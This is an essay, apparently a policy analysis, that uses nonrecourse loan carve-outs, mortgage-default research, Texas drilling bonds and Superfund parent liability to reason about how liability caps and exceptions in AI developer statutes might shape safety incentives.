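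The New Jersey case *Princeton Park v. SB Rental I* tested how far this reasoning goes. In 2001 a company borrowed $13.3 million on a property, and three individuals guaranteed the loan. The company later took out a $400,000 second mortgage, which it repaid after seven months. Taking it out without the lender's consent was a full-recourse trigger. The company stopped paying the main loan in 2006, partly because it had lost its only tenant. The court ordered the borrower and the guarantors to pay about $5.2 million, according to Crowell & Moring's *Court gives New Twist to Enforcement of Springing Guaranty* (2009).

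The appeals court enforced the carve-out even though the second mortgage had not harmed the lender and the borrower had paid it off more than a year before the default. According to the summary published by the New Jersey Courts (2009), the judges reasoned that even a temporary second mortgage could have affected the property's value and viability. A rule this strict is easy to apply, because the lender need only show that the borrower signed a second mortgage without consent. But a guarantor who breaks such a rule stays liable even after the breach is fixed. Lenders can soften this with a grace period. In the New York case *Brookhaven*, the guarantors became liable if a bankruptcy lasted more than 90 days, and they lost because it lasted much longer.

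The best-known failure is *Wells Fargo Bank, NA v Cherryland Mall Limited Partnership* (2013). According to the Michigan Court of Appeals' opinion, the owner of a Michigan shopping mall had an $8.7 million nonrecourse loan, and David Schostak had signed the guaranty. The owner defaulted when the mall's income could no longer support the debt. Wells Fargo, which by then held the loan, bought the mall at foreclosure for $6 million and sued for the remaining $2.1 million.

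The loan became full recourse if the borrower failed to keep its status as a single-purpose entity. The mortgage's section on that status included a promise to remain solvent, but none of its subsections used the words "single purpose entity" or marked which promises concerned that status, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2012) noted. In 2011 the Court of Appeals nevertheless held that insolvency for any reason broke the promise, so Schostak owed the whole shortfall and Wells Fargo did not need to show that anyone had misbehaved. A federal court in Michigan reached the same result in another case the same year.

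A company that owns one building becomes insolvent whenever the building is worth less than the loan, and nonrecourse loans exist to protect against that situation. The court read the carve-out as making the guarantor liable if the company became insolvent, which removed the protection in almost every case where it mattered. One commercial mortgage firm told state senators that more than half of its $2.8 billion in nonrecourse loans could count as insolvent.

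The Michigan Legislature responded within three months with the *Nonrecourse Mortgage Loan Act* (2012), which barred lenders from using a borrower's insolvency after the loan begins as a trigger for recourse. The act applied to existing loans and pending lawsuits. It did not affect triggers for voluntary bankruptcy, and lenders could still make loans with full recourse from the start. In 2013 the Court of Appeals reversed its earlier ruling because of the act. Wells Fargo complained that Schostak's allies had invented a crisis to rescue him, and the chairman of the state Republican Party was co-chief executive of Schostak's company. The judges found no evidence that the legislature had acted only for him, and noted that both parties had supported the act.

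Ohio passed a similar law, according to FBT Gibbons, and borrowers now negotiate solvency wording they used to accept without much thought. Some loans require only that the borrower "intends to remain solvent".

These lawsuits are poor evidence of how well carve-outs deter borrowers, because they involve only those whom the threat of liability failed to stop. In one Ohio case, *111 Debt Acquisition*, the borrower filed for bankruptcy even though doing so exposed its guarantors to a $20.9 million claim. The lawsuits are better evidence of which triggers work as the parties expected.

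### What the loan cases suggest for AI laws

The parts of a nonrecourse loan line up with those of an AI liability law as follows.

| Nonrecourse loan | AI developer protected by a statute |
|---|---|
| Company that owns one building | The developer, or a subsidiary that tests or releases models |
| Bank | Anyone a model could harm |
| Promise to take only the building | Cap or immunity |
| Building worth less than the debt | Catastrophe that costs more than the cap |
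| Second mortgage without consent | Release without a required safety test |
| Guarantor's personal wealth | Usually no equivalent |

Exceptions work best when an outsider can observe the act that triggers them, such as a second mortgage, which appears in land records, or a bankruptcy filing, which appears in court records. Some guaranties use a vaguer trigger, applying if the borrower "materially impedes" the lender's efforts to enforce the loan, and CommercialSearch warns that even asking a court for a temporary order could count. An AI law could use an observable trigger, such as releasing a model without a named test or failing to report a serious incident by a deadline. A recklessness trigger would require a court to decide what the company's staff knew and how seriously they took it, perhaps years later and from evidence the company holds.

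But observable triggers cover only the dangers someone thought to list. Lenders know the main ways an owner can damage a building's value and have had forty years to refine their lists, but nobody has a comparable list for frontier AI. A developer could pass every named test and still ignore its own engineers' warning about a danger the tests did not cover. A recklessness trigger would cover that case, so a legislature that wants both predictability and breadth may need both kinds.

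The trigger should also not punish developers for being honest. EY (2016) notes that one of the carve-outs the IRS considered applied when the borrower made certain admissions in writing. If an AI law removed protection when a developer admitted to a safety problem, staff would have a reason not to write the problem down. Removing protection for hiding the problem would instead encourage them to record it.

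The borrower should be able to avoid the trigger. According to White and Williams' *IRS Reverses Position on "Bad Boy" Guarantees*, the IRS concluded that guarantors would seldom have to pay because the borrower or guarantor controls whether the company files for bankruptcy or transfers the property. The owner in Cherryland could not avoid the trigger, because it could not control the property market. An AI developer controls which tests it runs and when it releases a model, but it has less control over whether foreign spies steal the model or a customer commits a crime with it. A trigger based on theft might therefore work better if it depended on whether the developer followed specified security measures.

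A law could instead remove a cap whenever an AI system killed more than, for example, 100 people. That would resemble the Cherryland trigger, because developers would lose their protection in the cases where it mattered most. But the case against it is weaker than it was in Michigan. Schostak did not cause property prices to fall, whereas a developer's precautions affect the chance of a catastrophe. Lenders had also agreed to bear the risk of a falling market, and the public has made no such agreement with AI developers. A trigger based on the harm would in effect abolish the cap for catastrophes, which a legislature might reasonably want.

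The penalty has to be large compared with what the borrower gains from the act. In the earlier example, a $300 million test facility cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. If the developer is strictly liable up to a $1 billion cap, and loses the cap if it hasn't bought the facility, then buying it means paying $300 million and expecting to lose another $5 million in liability. Without the facility, the developer expects to lose 1 percent of everything it has. So the facility is cheaper only if the developer has more than $30.5 billion to lose.

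That is a lower threshold than the $60 billion the developer would need under strict liability with no cap. The exception works like a negligence rule, because buying the facility removes almost all of the liability at once. A cap with a well-chosen exception can therefore give the developer more reason to take one precaution than unlimited liability does, but it weakens every other incentive. Once the developer has the facility, it expects to pay only $5 million a year for the remaining risk, so it has little reason to take precautions the exception leaves out or to hold back a dangerous model.

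In *Princeton Park*, the lender did not have to show that the second mortgage caused the default. Under an ordinary negligence rule, victims could lose because they cannot prove that the missing facility would have prevented their catastrophe. A statute could strengthen the exception by removing the cap for a developer that skips the facility, without requiring that proof. Victims would still have to show that the developer's model caused the harm.

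The timing of the penalty makes it a weaker deterrent for AI developers than for property owners. A property owner is most tempted to take money out of a building when it is already worth less than the debt, and at that point the bank can collect from the guarantor soon after it discovers the act. A developer that skips a safety test would pay nothing extra unless a catastrophe followed. If the chance of that is 1 percent a year, and skipping the test saves $300 million a year, the penalty would have to be at least $30 billion, or 100 times the yearly saving, to deter an owner who counts only expected dollars. A fine for skipping the test could be far smaller because it would not depend on a catastrophe.

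### Where the comparison breaks down

Lenders agree to nonrecourse terms and charge for them. Before lending, a bank can inspect the building, study the borrower's finances and choose what triggers recourse, and it can refuse the loan if the terms are bad. It also keeps some control after lending, because many carve-outs apply only if the borrower acts without the bank's consent. The borrower in *Princeton Park* could have asked for consent before taking out the second mortgage.

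The future victims of an AI catastrophe cannot negotiate with the developer, so a legislature has to bargain for them. The Michigan episode is a reason for caution about how well that would go. Property developers told senators that they would lose financing because of the court's ruling, and the legislature rewrote the terms of existing loans in their favour. Wells Fargo was a large bank with lawyers in the case, but victims of a future epidemic would have no such representative if AI developers asked a legislature to narrow an exception. A regulator that had to approve certain releases could play part of the bank's role, if it had the staff and information to judge those releases.

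The bank's loss is also limited. In the office building example, the guarantor could owe at most the $14 million balance plus interest and costs, and the sale of the building would normally cover much of that. The bank can compare this maximum with the guarantor's wealth before it lends. The cost of a catastrophe has no such maximum. It might be $10 billion or $1 trillion, so no one could check in advance that a developer was able to pay.

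The ceiling affects incentives as well as compensation. A guarantor with enough money must pay for every extra dollar of damage to the building, so she has a reason to limit the damage even after a trigger has made her liable. An exception gives a developer no reason to limit further harm once the harm exceeds its assets.

The most important difference is the guarantor. The investor in the office building is protected both by the bank's promise to take only the building and by the company she set up to own it. If only the bank's promise fell away, the bank could sue the company for the missing $3 million, but the company would have nothing left to pay with. The guaranty lets the bank collect from the investor's own money despite both protections, which is why lenders insist on it.

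An exception in an AI statute normally removes only the limit on liability that the statute created. If a developer lost a $1 billion cap by skipping a required test, limited liability would still protect its shareholders. Victims could collect only what the developer had, or only what a subsidiary had if the subsidiary did the dangerous work and the parent was not itself at fault.

The table below applies this to the decision about the test facility. Each row shows what the owners expect to lose each year if they skip the facility and so give up the cap. With the facility, they would pay $305 million, including expected liability under the cap.

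| Who answers for the harm after the cap is gone | Most the victims can collect | Expected yearly loss without the facility | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary with $2 billion | $2 billion | $20 million | Skip it |
| Developer with $20 billion | $20 billion | $200 million | Skip it |
| Developer, with a guaranty from a parent worth $500 billion | $100 billion | $1 billion | Buy it |

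In the first two rows, the exception fails even though its trigger is clear, is within the developer's control and does not require proof of causation. Better wording would not fix this, because the promise to pay is backed by too little money.

A loan guaranty also tends to bind the person who makes the decisions. The developers in *Blue Hills* controlled the borrowing company, and their own money was at stake when they decided to keep the settlement. AI executives normally give no such guaranty, but one could make them more careful even if it covered almost none of the harm.

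Even a wealthy guarantor can be unable to pay when the guarantee is needed. Many property guarantors own other buildings, and a crash that makes one building worth less than its loan also lowers the value of the rest. The problem would be worse for an AI guarantor with most of its wealth in AI companies, because a catastrophe could wipe out much of that wealth just as victims began to claim it.

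## Does the threat of personal loss change whether borrowers default?

The best evidence comes from American home loans, because states differ on whether a lender can take more than the house from a borrower who defaults. When a foreclosed house sells for less than the debt, lenders in most states can seek a deficiency judgment, a court order that makes the borrower pay the difference. Arizona and Oregon forbid these judgments on most homes. Minnesota allows them, but a jury must first decide what the house was worth, so lenders seldom find them worth seeking. A homeowner in Arizona therefore has much the same protection as the office investor with a nonrecourse loan, while a homeowner in Florida can lose savings as well as the house.

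### Homeowners with and without recourse

Ghent and Kudlyak (2011), in *Recourse and Residential Mortgage Default*, tested whether this protection makes people more likely to default. In a 2010 working paper, they describe a sample of 2.9 million loans from 1997 to 2008, of which 43,353 ended in default. They estimated for each month how likely each borrower was to be underwater, meaning the house was worth less than the debt, and accounted for credit scores, loan terms and state unemployment.

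At the level of risk typical of loans in default, borrowers in nonrecourse states were 30 percent more likely to default than similar borrowers in recourse states, so recourse prevented about 23 percent of the defaults that would have occurred without it. The gap was only 6 percent for the average borrower in the sample, who had a 1 percent chance of owing more than the home was worth and therefore little reason to default.

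The threat of personal loss also matters little to people with nothing else to lose. For homes worth less than $200,000 when the owner took out the loan, Ghent and Kudlyak found no difference in default between recourse and nonrecourse states. Borrowers in nonrecourse states were 81 percent more likely to default on homes worth between $300,000 and $500,000, and about twice as likely between $500,000 and $750,000. Owners of expensive homes tend to have savings and income that a lender can take, and may find it harder to escape the debt through bankruptcy. But the gap narrowed to 60 percent between $750,000 and $1 million, and there was no significant effect above $1 million, which is hard to explain by wealth alone.

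The difficulty of suing also made a difference. In states that allow deficiency judgments but make them impractical to get, borrowers were slightly less willing to default than in states that ban them, but much more willing than in states where lenders could easily sue. A recklessness trigger in an AI law would be slow and costly to prove, so it could lose some of its deterrent effect in the same way.

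A low number of lawsuits is poor evidence that the threat of being sued has no effect on borrowers. In Ghent and Kudlyak's model, a lender with recourse rarely uses it, because the threat persuades the borrower either to keep paying or to give up the house quickly in return for release from the debt. Consistent with the model, defaults in recourse states ended more often than in other states with the borrower selling the house or handing over the deed, which usually costs the lender less than a contested foreclosure.

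An AI developer might cooperate similarly after an accident, for example by withdrawing a model at once and opening its records to investigators. But the homeowner cooperates because one lender can promise to drop its claim. A developer facing thousands of victims would have nobody to make that bargain with, unless a statute let a court or regulator reduce what it owed.

Economists disagree about how large the recourse effect is. States without recourse include California and Arizona, where defaults rose sharply in the housing crash, so differences in default rates between recourse and non-recourse states could reflect something else about those states. Ghent and Kudlyak added a separate control for each state and found a slightly larger effect. But *Default Option Exercise over the Financial Crisis and beyond* reports that borrowers in recourse states were not significantly less likely to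 default. Bhutta, Dokko and Shan (2017), in *Consumer Ruthlessness and Mortgage Default during the 2007 to 2009 Housing Bust*, found that borrowers keep paying long after walking away would save them money, and that recourse is not the main reason they do.

### How many defaults do borrowers choose?

Recourse can deter only the defaults that people choose. Someone who has lost their job and spent their savings will stop paying no matter what the law allows the lender to collect.

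An earlier working paper, Bhutta, Dokko and Shan (2010), *The Depth of Negative Equity and Mortgage Default Decisions*, examined people who bought homes in Arizona, California, Florida and Nevada in 2006, near the top of the market, with riskier-than-prime loans that covered the whole price. Almost 80 percent had defaulted by September 2009. After separating out defaults that followed lost jobs and other income shocks, Bhutta and colleagues estimated that the median borrower would not choose to default until the debt exceeded the home's value by 62 percent, or $324,000 owed on a house worth $200,000.

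Gerardi, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2015), in *Can't Pay or Won't Pay?*, used a long-running American survey to reconstruct the budgets of 7,404 households with mortgages between 2009 and 2013. About 38 percent of the households in default could have paid without cutting their spending. Almost 30 percent could have paid only by falling below a subsistence budget, and the rest would have had to spend less than before. These figures suggest that many defaults are strategic, but nearly 96 percent of borrowers who had little or no equity in their homes and could afford the payments were up to date. Losing a job raised the likelihood of default as much as a 35 percent fall in equity.

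The 38 percent figure is probably too high, because a survey can miss a medical bill, or a cut in hours after the interview, and so make a family in trouble look able to pay. To deal with this problem, Ganong and Noel (2020), in *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?*, linked the mortgage records and bank accounts of 3.2 million JPMorgan Chase customers. They began with defaulters whose homes were worth more than their debts. These people can't have defaulted because they were underwater, so something must have gone wrong in their lives, and their accounts show income dropping sharply in the months before default.

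Ganong and Noel then compared that drop with the drop among underwater defaulters. Suppose income fell by $1,000 a month on average in the first group and did not fall among underwater borrowers who kept paying. If half of the underwater defaulters had left purely by choice, their average drop would be about $500. The two groups' drops were nearly the same, which implies that only 6 percent of underwater defaults were purely strategic. Ganong and Noel attribute 70 percent to bad events alone. The remaining 24 percent would not have happened without both a bad event and a house worth less than the debt. Earlier estimates of the strategic share ran from 30 to 70 percent.

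These results are consistent with recourse having a limited effect on default. By Ganong and Noel's estimates, removing negative equity would prevent only 30 percent of underwater defaults. Recourse takes away the gain from abandoning an underwater house, so it could hardly prevent more than that. Ghent and Kudlyak's main result implies that recourse prevents 23 percent of defaults, which is within that limit, but their result for homes worth $500,000 to $750,000 implies 50 percent. Either owners of expensive homes are far more calculating than most people or one of the estimates is wrong.

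### Conscience and beliefs about the law

Moral objections may partly explain why many people keep paying on a bad investment. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2011), in *The Determinants of Attitudes towards Strategic Default on Mortgages*, surveyed American households every quarter from December 2008 to September 2010. They asked whether people would walk away from a house worth $50,000, $100,000 or $150,000 less than the mortgage, even if they could afford the payments. Eighty-two percent thought this was morally wrong, and those people were 9.9 percentage points less likely to say they would do it. Some respondents may have shaped their moral answer to match their earlier answer about walking away, so the survey varied the order of the questions. Correcting for this shrank the effect but did not eliminate it.

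State law, by contrast, made no difference to what people said they would do. Respondents put the chance that a bank would pursue a defaulter at 53.4 percent on average, and the figure was the same in recourse and nonrecourse states. Many evidently did not know the law where they lived. The questions were hypothetical, though, and owners of expensive homes may have consulted a lawyer before they actually defaulted, which could explain why Ghent and Kudlyak found an effect in real loans.

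Frontier developers have lawyers and would know whether an exception applied to them. They would still have to guess how strictly courts would enforce it, and the first cases would shape that guess. Guiso and colleagues found that people who knew a strategic defaulter thought banks were less likely to pursue defaulters, and were more willing to default themselves. If the first developer to lose its liability cap settled for a small sum, its rivals would have a similar reason to worry less about enforcement.

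The survey's finding about morality is harder to apply to AI developers. Most people in the survey felt a moral obligation to repay a bank, and an AI executive may feel a much stronger one not to get people killed. That could make a developer more careful than financial incentives alone would. But unlike a homeowner, who can decide alone, an executive answers to investors and competes with companies whose managers may have fewer scruples.

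### Borrowers who defaulted to win better terms

Homeowners were slow to walk away from their houses, but some responded within weeks when defaulting brought a clear reward. In October 2008 the mortgage company Countrywide settled lawsuits by state attorneys general over its lending practices, agreeing to offer easier terms to borrowers with subprime loans (loans to people with weak credit) who were at least 60 days behind on their payments. Some of these borrowers would get their low introductory interest rate back for five years without having to prove their income. The settlement was widely publicized, and Countrywide was not due to start contacting borrowers until December, so people who were up to date had time to fall behind.

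Mayer, Morrison and colleagues (2014), in *Mortgage Modification and Strategic Behavior*, compared Countrywide's borrowers with similar borrowers whose loans other companies handled. Countrywide's monthly delinquency rate rose by more than half a percentage point relative to the comparison group, or about 10 percent. The rise was largest among borrowers who had seemed least likely to default.

An earlier working paper on the settlement, Mayer and colleagues (2011), gives further signs that borrowers chose to default. The effect exceeded 20 percent among borrowers with plenty of unused credit on their cards. Countrywide's borrowers did not fall behind on their credit cards or second mortgages, which the settlement did not cover. Defaults also did not rise among Countrywide customers with better credit and fixed-rate loans, who did not qualify for help.

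These borrowers were not giving up their homes, which helps explain why they acted when so many underwater owners did not. The gain was also immediate, and the rule for getting it was simple.

An easily observed trigger is therefore also easy to manipulate. Countrywide could quickly check whether a borrower was 60 days behind, but anyone could qualify by missing two payments. Mayer and colleagues contrast this with a program that audits each borrower's circumstances, which is harder to manipulate but slower. A statute that protects any developer with a published safety plan would also rely on an easily observed trigger. Developers would publish plans because doing so costs little, and the least expensive plan that satisfied the wording might do nothing to prevent an accident. Requiring an independent expert to judge the plan would make it harder to get protection with an ineffective plan,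 but would also make the protection less predictable.

### Companies that borrow against buildings

Companies resemble AI developers more closely than homeowners do, because they have professional advisers and nobody has to leave a family home. The best loan data come from Glancy and colleagues, who studied 81,894 commercial property loans from the largest American banks. They found that banks offer lower interest rates and slightly larger loans in return for recourse. About 79 percent of the loans had recourse, but these made up only 45 percent of the money lent, because the biggest loans usually went without it.

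When hotels and shops lost their income to the pandemic in the spring of 2020, many owners asked their banks for easier terms. Glancy and colleagues estimate that banks would have changed the terms of 12 percent of loans in the second quarter if no loan had recourse, and 6 percent if every loan did. Among borrowers who got relief, those whose loans had recourse were about 7 percentage points less likely to be allowed to add unpaid interest to the loan. Even so, missed payments and cuts in the banks' internal credit ratings rose about equally for loans with and without recourse.

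The most likely explanation is bargaining power. An owner who risks only the building can threaten to hand it over, and a bank that doesn't want to run a hotel will make concessions. An owner with other wealth at stake can't threaten this as credibly and finds the money elsewhere. So recourse changed who bore the loss even where it did not change how many borrowers defaulted. Removing an AI developer's liability cap might likewise mainly affect settlement talks, where victims who could claim everything the company owns would get better offers.

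The pattern was different when interest rates rose. After 2022, banks were less likely to extend the repayment date of nonrecourse loans, according to CRE Daily's *Fed Paper Challenges “Extend And Pretend” CRE Narrative*, which summarizes later research by Glancy, a Federal Reserve economist. Glancy found that banks sought new money from the owners instead of giving them cheap credit. Nonrecourse borrowers can win concessions in a slump that everyone expects to end soon, but when the trouble may last, a bank has less reason to wait for a borrower whose other assets it can't reach.

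Whether recourse stops companies from defaulting is less clear. According to Glancy and colleagues, Binder and Kim's *Recourse and Default in Bank Portfolio CRE Lending* (2019) found that recourse does little to predict which commercial property loans will default. Recourse could still deter default, because banks may demand it from owners they consider risky, and the threat could bring those owners' default rate down to about that of safer borrowers. Banks also often change a loan's terms before the borrower misses a payment, so the default figures miss some strategic behavior by borrowers.

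Other evidence does suggest that companies act strategically. Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein (2022), in *Loan Modifications and the Commercial Real Estate Market*, compared loans that banks keep with loans that lenders pool and sell to investors. Banks change terms more readily, and their loans perform better when a building's income falls. But among buildings under less stress, bank loans had more late payments, as one would expect if some owners who could pay fell behind to get a better deal, much as Countrywide's borrowers did.

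### Nobody has isolated the effect of carve-outs

No published study appears to separate the effect of carve-outs from that of recourse in general. This matters for AI laws because their exceptions resemble carve-outs, and evidence that full recourse deters default doesn't show that carve-outs deter the acts they list.

The nearest thing to evidence is a drop in bankruptcies. Earlier property slumps produced waves of filings under Chapter 11, the American procedure that protects a company from its creditors while it reorganizes. *What Happened to Real Estate Bankruptcies?* notes that companies owning a single property made very few such filings in the Great Recession. It attributes this both to guaranties that take effect when the borrower files and to a 2005 change in bankruptcy law. Both applied across the country by the time of the recession, so a simple comparison with earlier slumps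 can't separate their effects.

The threat of personal loss can keep a borrower from filing for bankruptcy. In the *Boespflug* dispute, lenders put $250 million into a resort, and one lender required the borrower's two main owners to sign a carve-out guaranty. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, the guaranty kept the borrower from filing because filing would have cost more than it saved. But the owner in *111 Debt Acquisition* filed despite a similar guaranty, and two cases aren't enough to tell which response is typical.

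The gap in research has practical causes. Many of the nonrecourse loans of the boom years had carve-outs, as Ginsburg notes in *On Appeal*, so researchers have few loans without them for comparison. The nonrecourse bank loans that Glancy and colleagues studied probably had carve-outs too. Carve-outs target acts other than default, such as keeping the rent, so a researcher would have to count those acts, many of which never become public.

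Studying Michigan's 2012 law against insolvency triggers would reveal little about how borrowers respond to triggers they can avoid, because borrowers could not control whether they became insolvent. This limits the law's value as a natural experiment, even though it changed existing guaranties in one state while those in most others stayed the same. A better test would follow borrowers before and after lenders added one avoidable trigger, such as taking out a second mortgage, and compare them with borrowers whose guaranties did not change.

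### From default to precaution

A borrower decides whether to default after the loss has happened. She can look up what her house is worth and what she owes, and if she owes $100,000 more than the house is worth, she gains roughly that much by defaulting on a nonrecourse loan. An AI developer decides on precautions before any loss, without knowing how likely one is. None of the default studies measures how people respond to a threat this remote.

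The difference in timing doesn't always weaken deterrence. By the time a property investor wants to default, a crash may already have shrunk her other assets, whereas an AI developer chooses its precautions while it is still rich.

The property research comes closest to measuring precaution when it compares how buildings performed after the loan. If recourse made owners much more careful, their buildings should have earned more. Glancy and colleagues found no significant difference in income growth, and buildings with recourse loans were slightly more likely to suffer a large fall in income. They made this comparison to check whether recourse borrowers were riskier to begin with, and they assumed that recourse itself doesn't affect a building's income. The result is only weak evidence against an effect on care, because banks may demand recourse from riskier borrowers, and greater care could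 have offset that extra risk.

The wealth pattern in home loans probably carries over to AI developers, with a thinly funded subsidiary acting like the owner of a cheap house. The home loan results concern people who stood to lose their own money through their own decisions, so they fit a personal guaranty from an AI executive better than they fit liability that falls on a large company with thousands of shareholders.

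Finally, most defaults were not choices, and many AI accidents may not be calculated gambles either. They may come from a misconfigured network or an unread warning. Unlike a homeowner, who can do little to avoid losing a job, a developer can pay people to look for its mistakes, and a larger potential loss gives it a reason to hire more of these people. Studies of polluting firms offer a more direct test of whether larger potential losses lead companies to spend more on safety, because those firms decide how much to spend before anyone gets hurt.

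## Do firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause take more risk?

Polluting firms tend to take more risk when they can avoid paying for the damage. The best evidence comes from three changes in American law that affected how much these firms, their owners or their lenders could lose. In 1998 the Supreme Court made it harder to charge parent companies for cleaning up their subsidiaries' toxic waste, and the subsidiaries then released more of it. In 2002 Texas began requiring financial guarantees from all its oil and gas producers, and the small ones broke fewer pollution rules. After a 2008 ruling that some cleanup duties survive bankruptcy, heavily polluting firms near bankruptcy released less toxic waste. None of these changes involved a catastrophe, so they are better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it would be for an AI developer.

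### Texas drillers who had to buy bonds

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studies oil and gas producers in Texas, many of which could escape cleanup costs by closing down. A well can leak into groundwater after it stops producing, so Texas requires its owner to plug it with cement. At the state's estimate of $2 per foot, plugging a well of average depth cost about $6,600 in 2001. An owner whose wells were running dry could avoid that cost by dissolving the company and leaving the wells to the state, which plugs these "orphan wells" at public expense. Orphan wells caused 17 percent of the groundwater contamination incidents detected in the Texas oil and gas industry between 1983 and 2008, according to an early version of the research, *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015).

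Fines did little to stop this. Most of Texas's 5,302 producers had revenues below $1 million in 2001, and the state collected only about a third of the penalties it imposed for oil and gas violations in 2001 and 2002. The rest usually went unpaid because the company had gone out of business and had no assets left.

A law passed in June 2001 made this escape harder. Since 1991, the state had let firms with clean records pay $100 a year instead of providing a bond, and most had done so. From March 2002, a producer renewing its annual licence had to provide a bond or, until 2004, pay a steep fee. Nearly all the firms that provided bonds bought them from an insurer or a bank. If the producer closed and left pollution or unplugged wells behind, the issuer would pay the state up to the value of the bond and then try to recover the money from the producer.

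A firm with up to ten wells could cover them all with a $25,000 bond. Insurers usually charged 1 to 2.5 percent of a bond's value each year, but could charge more than 10 or 15 percent if a firm had weak finances or a poor safety record. The bond would cost a safe firm about $500 a year at 2 percent and a risky one $3,750 at 15 percent. Some insurers also demanded collateral. The bond made a firm that had ignored the cost of its pollution pay part of it in advance.

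The Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in Texas, sets each firm's renewal month, so firms could not choose when the rule would first apply to them. Boomhower compared firms that renewed just before March 2002 with firms that renewed just after. The *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* estimates that the rule raised the share of firms leaving the industry by roughly 5 to 7 percentage points, from the usual 10 percent or so. The table shows how departures varied by firm size.

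| Firms by output | Left in the year before the rule | Left in the rule's first year |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Neighbouring Louisiana had no such jump, so a national slump in the industry is an unlikely explanation. Boomhower also found that the firms that left had broken 42 percent more rules per well than those that stayed. Owners have the most to gain from abandoning wells when plugging them would cost a lot relative to revenue. About 22 percent of the firms that left would have needed more than two years' revenue to plug all their wells, compared with 9.5 percent of those that stayed.

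Other operators took over about 88 percent of the leases that belonged to firms that left the industry. Boomhower concludes that most of the production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, while some high-cost production ended. Small firms that stayed in business cut their output by about 5 percent on average once they had to buy a bond.

Among the smallest 80 percent of firms, violations of water protection rules fell by 33 percent per lease, according to Boomhower. Large drillers showed no meaningful change, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Theory would predict this difference, since large firms could already expect to pay for their own damage and the bond gave them little new reason to be careful. Departing firms orphaned about 3 wells a month, down from about 16.

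Most of this improvement seems to have come from firms changing their practices rather than from bad firms leaving. In the 2015 version, violations per well fell by 19 percent across all firms and by 16 percent among firms that stayed throughout, though these estimates are too imprecise to support an exact split.

The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on departures. Boomhower could use renewal dates to separate the rule's effect on departures from the effects of other events. For violations, he had to compare the years before and after June 2001, so another change in Texas around then could have contributed to the drop in violations. He found eight other new or amended state rules from 2001 and 2002, but they were mostly procedural and unlikely to have reduced pollution. Inspectors may also have recorded fewer violations because they inspected less often, but that would not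 easily explain why only small drillers improved.

A fall in blowouts is harder to credit to the bonds. A blowout, in which drillers lose control of the pressure in a well, can cost tens of millions of dollars. Boomhower found that blowouts per active drilling rig fell by 69 percent in Texas, or by 51 percent after he allowed for changes in Louisiana, though the second figure could be anywhere from about 5 to 97 percent. In his 2015 figures, the small firms that together produced a fifth of the state's oil and gas accounted for only 40 percent of blowouts. If only those firms had become more careful, blowouts could not have fallen by much more than 40 percent. A fall as large as either estimate would therefore mean that larger firms improved too, which the judgment-proof problem does not predict, or that something else reduced blowouts.

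The bonds did not end the problem of orphan wells. *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (Cowan 2026) reports that the state's bill for plugging and cleaning them up has reached a record $202 million, because there are more of them, they are deeper and the work costs more. Large operators' bonds were also small relative to their plugging costs. In 2001 a firm with 200 wells of average depth would have needed about $1.3 million to plug them, but a $250,000 bond would have met the bonding requirement for all of them. Such a firm could still save money by walking away if it had few other assets.

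### Subsidiaries whose parents gained protection

The Texas law applied to companies with little money of their own. Large corporate groups can create such companies by putting hazardous work into a subsidiary. *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) affected how much money they could save by doing this.

The American Superfund law of 1980 makes the owners and operators of a toxic site pay to clean it up, even after it has closed. A cleanup costs $43 million on average. If that bankrupts the subsidiary that ran the site, the government may pursue the parent company. Federal appeals courts had disagreed about when a parent had to pay until the Supreme Court ruled on the question in *Bestfoods* in 1998. Seven regional appeals courts could hold a parent liable for controlling its subsidiary, and three of those required only that it had the power to do so. Four others required the government to show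 that the parent had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. The Supreme Court rejected the control tests, ruling that a parent was liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting site itself.

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the seven circuits where parents gained protection with plants in the other four, where little changed. They compared plants that had the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals, so a change affecting a whole company or chemical could not explain the result. In a working paper with the same title, Akey and Appel (2020) describe a sample of 6,953 parent companies between 1994 and 2003, with an average of about three plants each.

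In the five years after the ruling, subsidiaries whose parents gained protection raised their ground emissions, such as waste sent to landfills, by 5 to 9 percent relative to other subsidiaries. The increase was about 17 percent where the parent was publicly traded. The extra waste included chemicals known to harm people. Emissions to air and water did not change significantly, as expected if weaker liability caused the increase, because Superfund cleanups deal mainly with contaminated ground. Plants without a parent company did not pollute more, which suggests that the cause was not a local boom or a regional change in attitudes.

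The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Akey and Appel added one pound to every emissions figure before taking logarithms, and that choice can affect the estimate because only about one in eight records showed any ground emissions. They report that adding 1,000 pounds instead made no material difference. Plants also report their own emissions, but they have little to gain from lying because the penalties are for false reports, not high emissions.

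Production and employment at the affected plants stayed about the same, so the increase did not come from higher output. The plants took fewer steps to prevent pollution, as measured by the number of steps they reported to regulators rather than the money they spent. Akey and Appel found about 15 to 17 percent fewer changes to production processes, such as new equipment, but no drop in changes to operating practices, such as better record keeping or maintenance schedules. Equipment usually costs more than record keeping, so the plants probably cut back on the more expensive precautions and kept the cheaper ones.

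Parents may also have left their subsidiaries with less money. The share of subsidiaries with a high-risk credit score rose by nearly a quarter from its usual 4.3 percent. A parent loses less money when a weaker subsidiary fails, so parents could have been stripping assets as New York taxi owners did, though to a lesser degree. The extra pollution could also have weakened the subsidiaries, if cleanups and penalties used up their money. Akey and Appel found no clear increase in the number of subsidiaries that closed.

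A parent's protection from liability matters only when its subsidiary cannot pay, so the effect should have been largest among financially weak subsidiaries. Emissions rose mainly at plants with below-average credit scores. The effect was also about three times as large where the parent was closer to financial distress, and more than four times as large where the parent was already paying for cleanups. A company short of cash may put off spending on pollution control even when it would save money in the long run.

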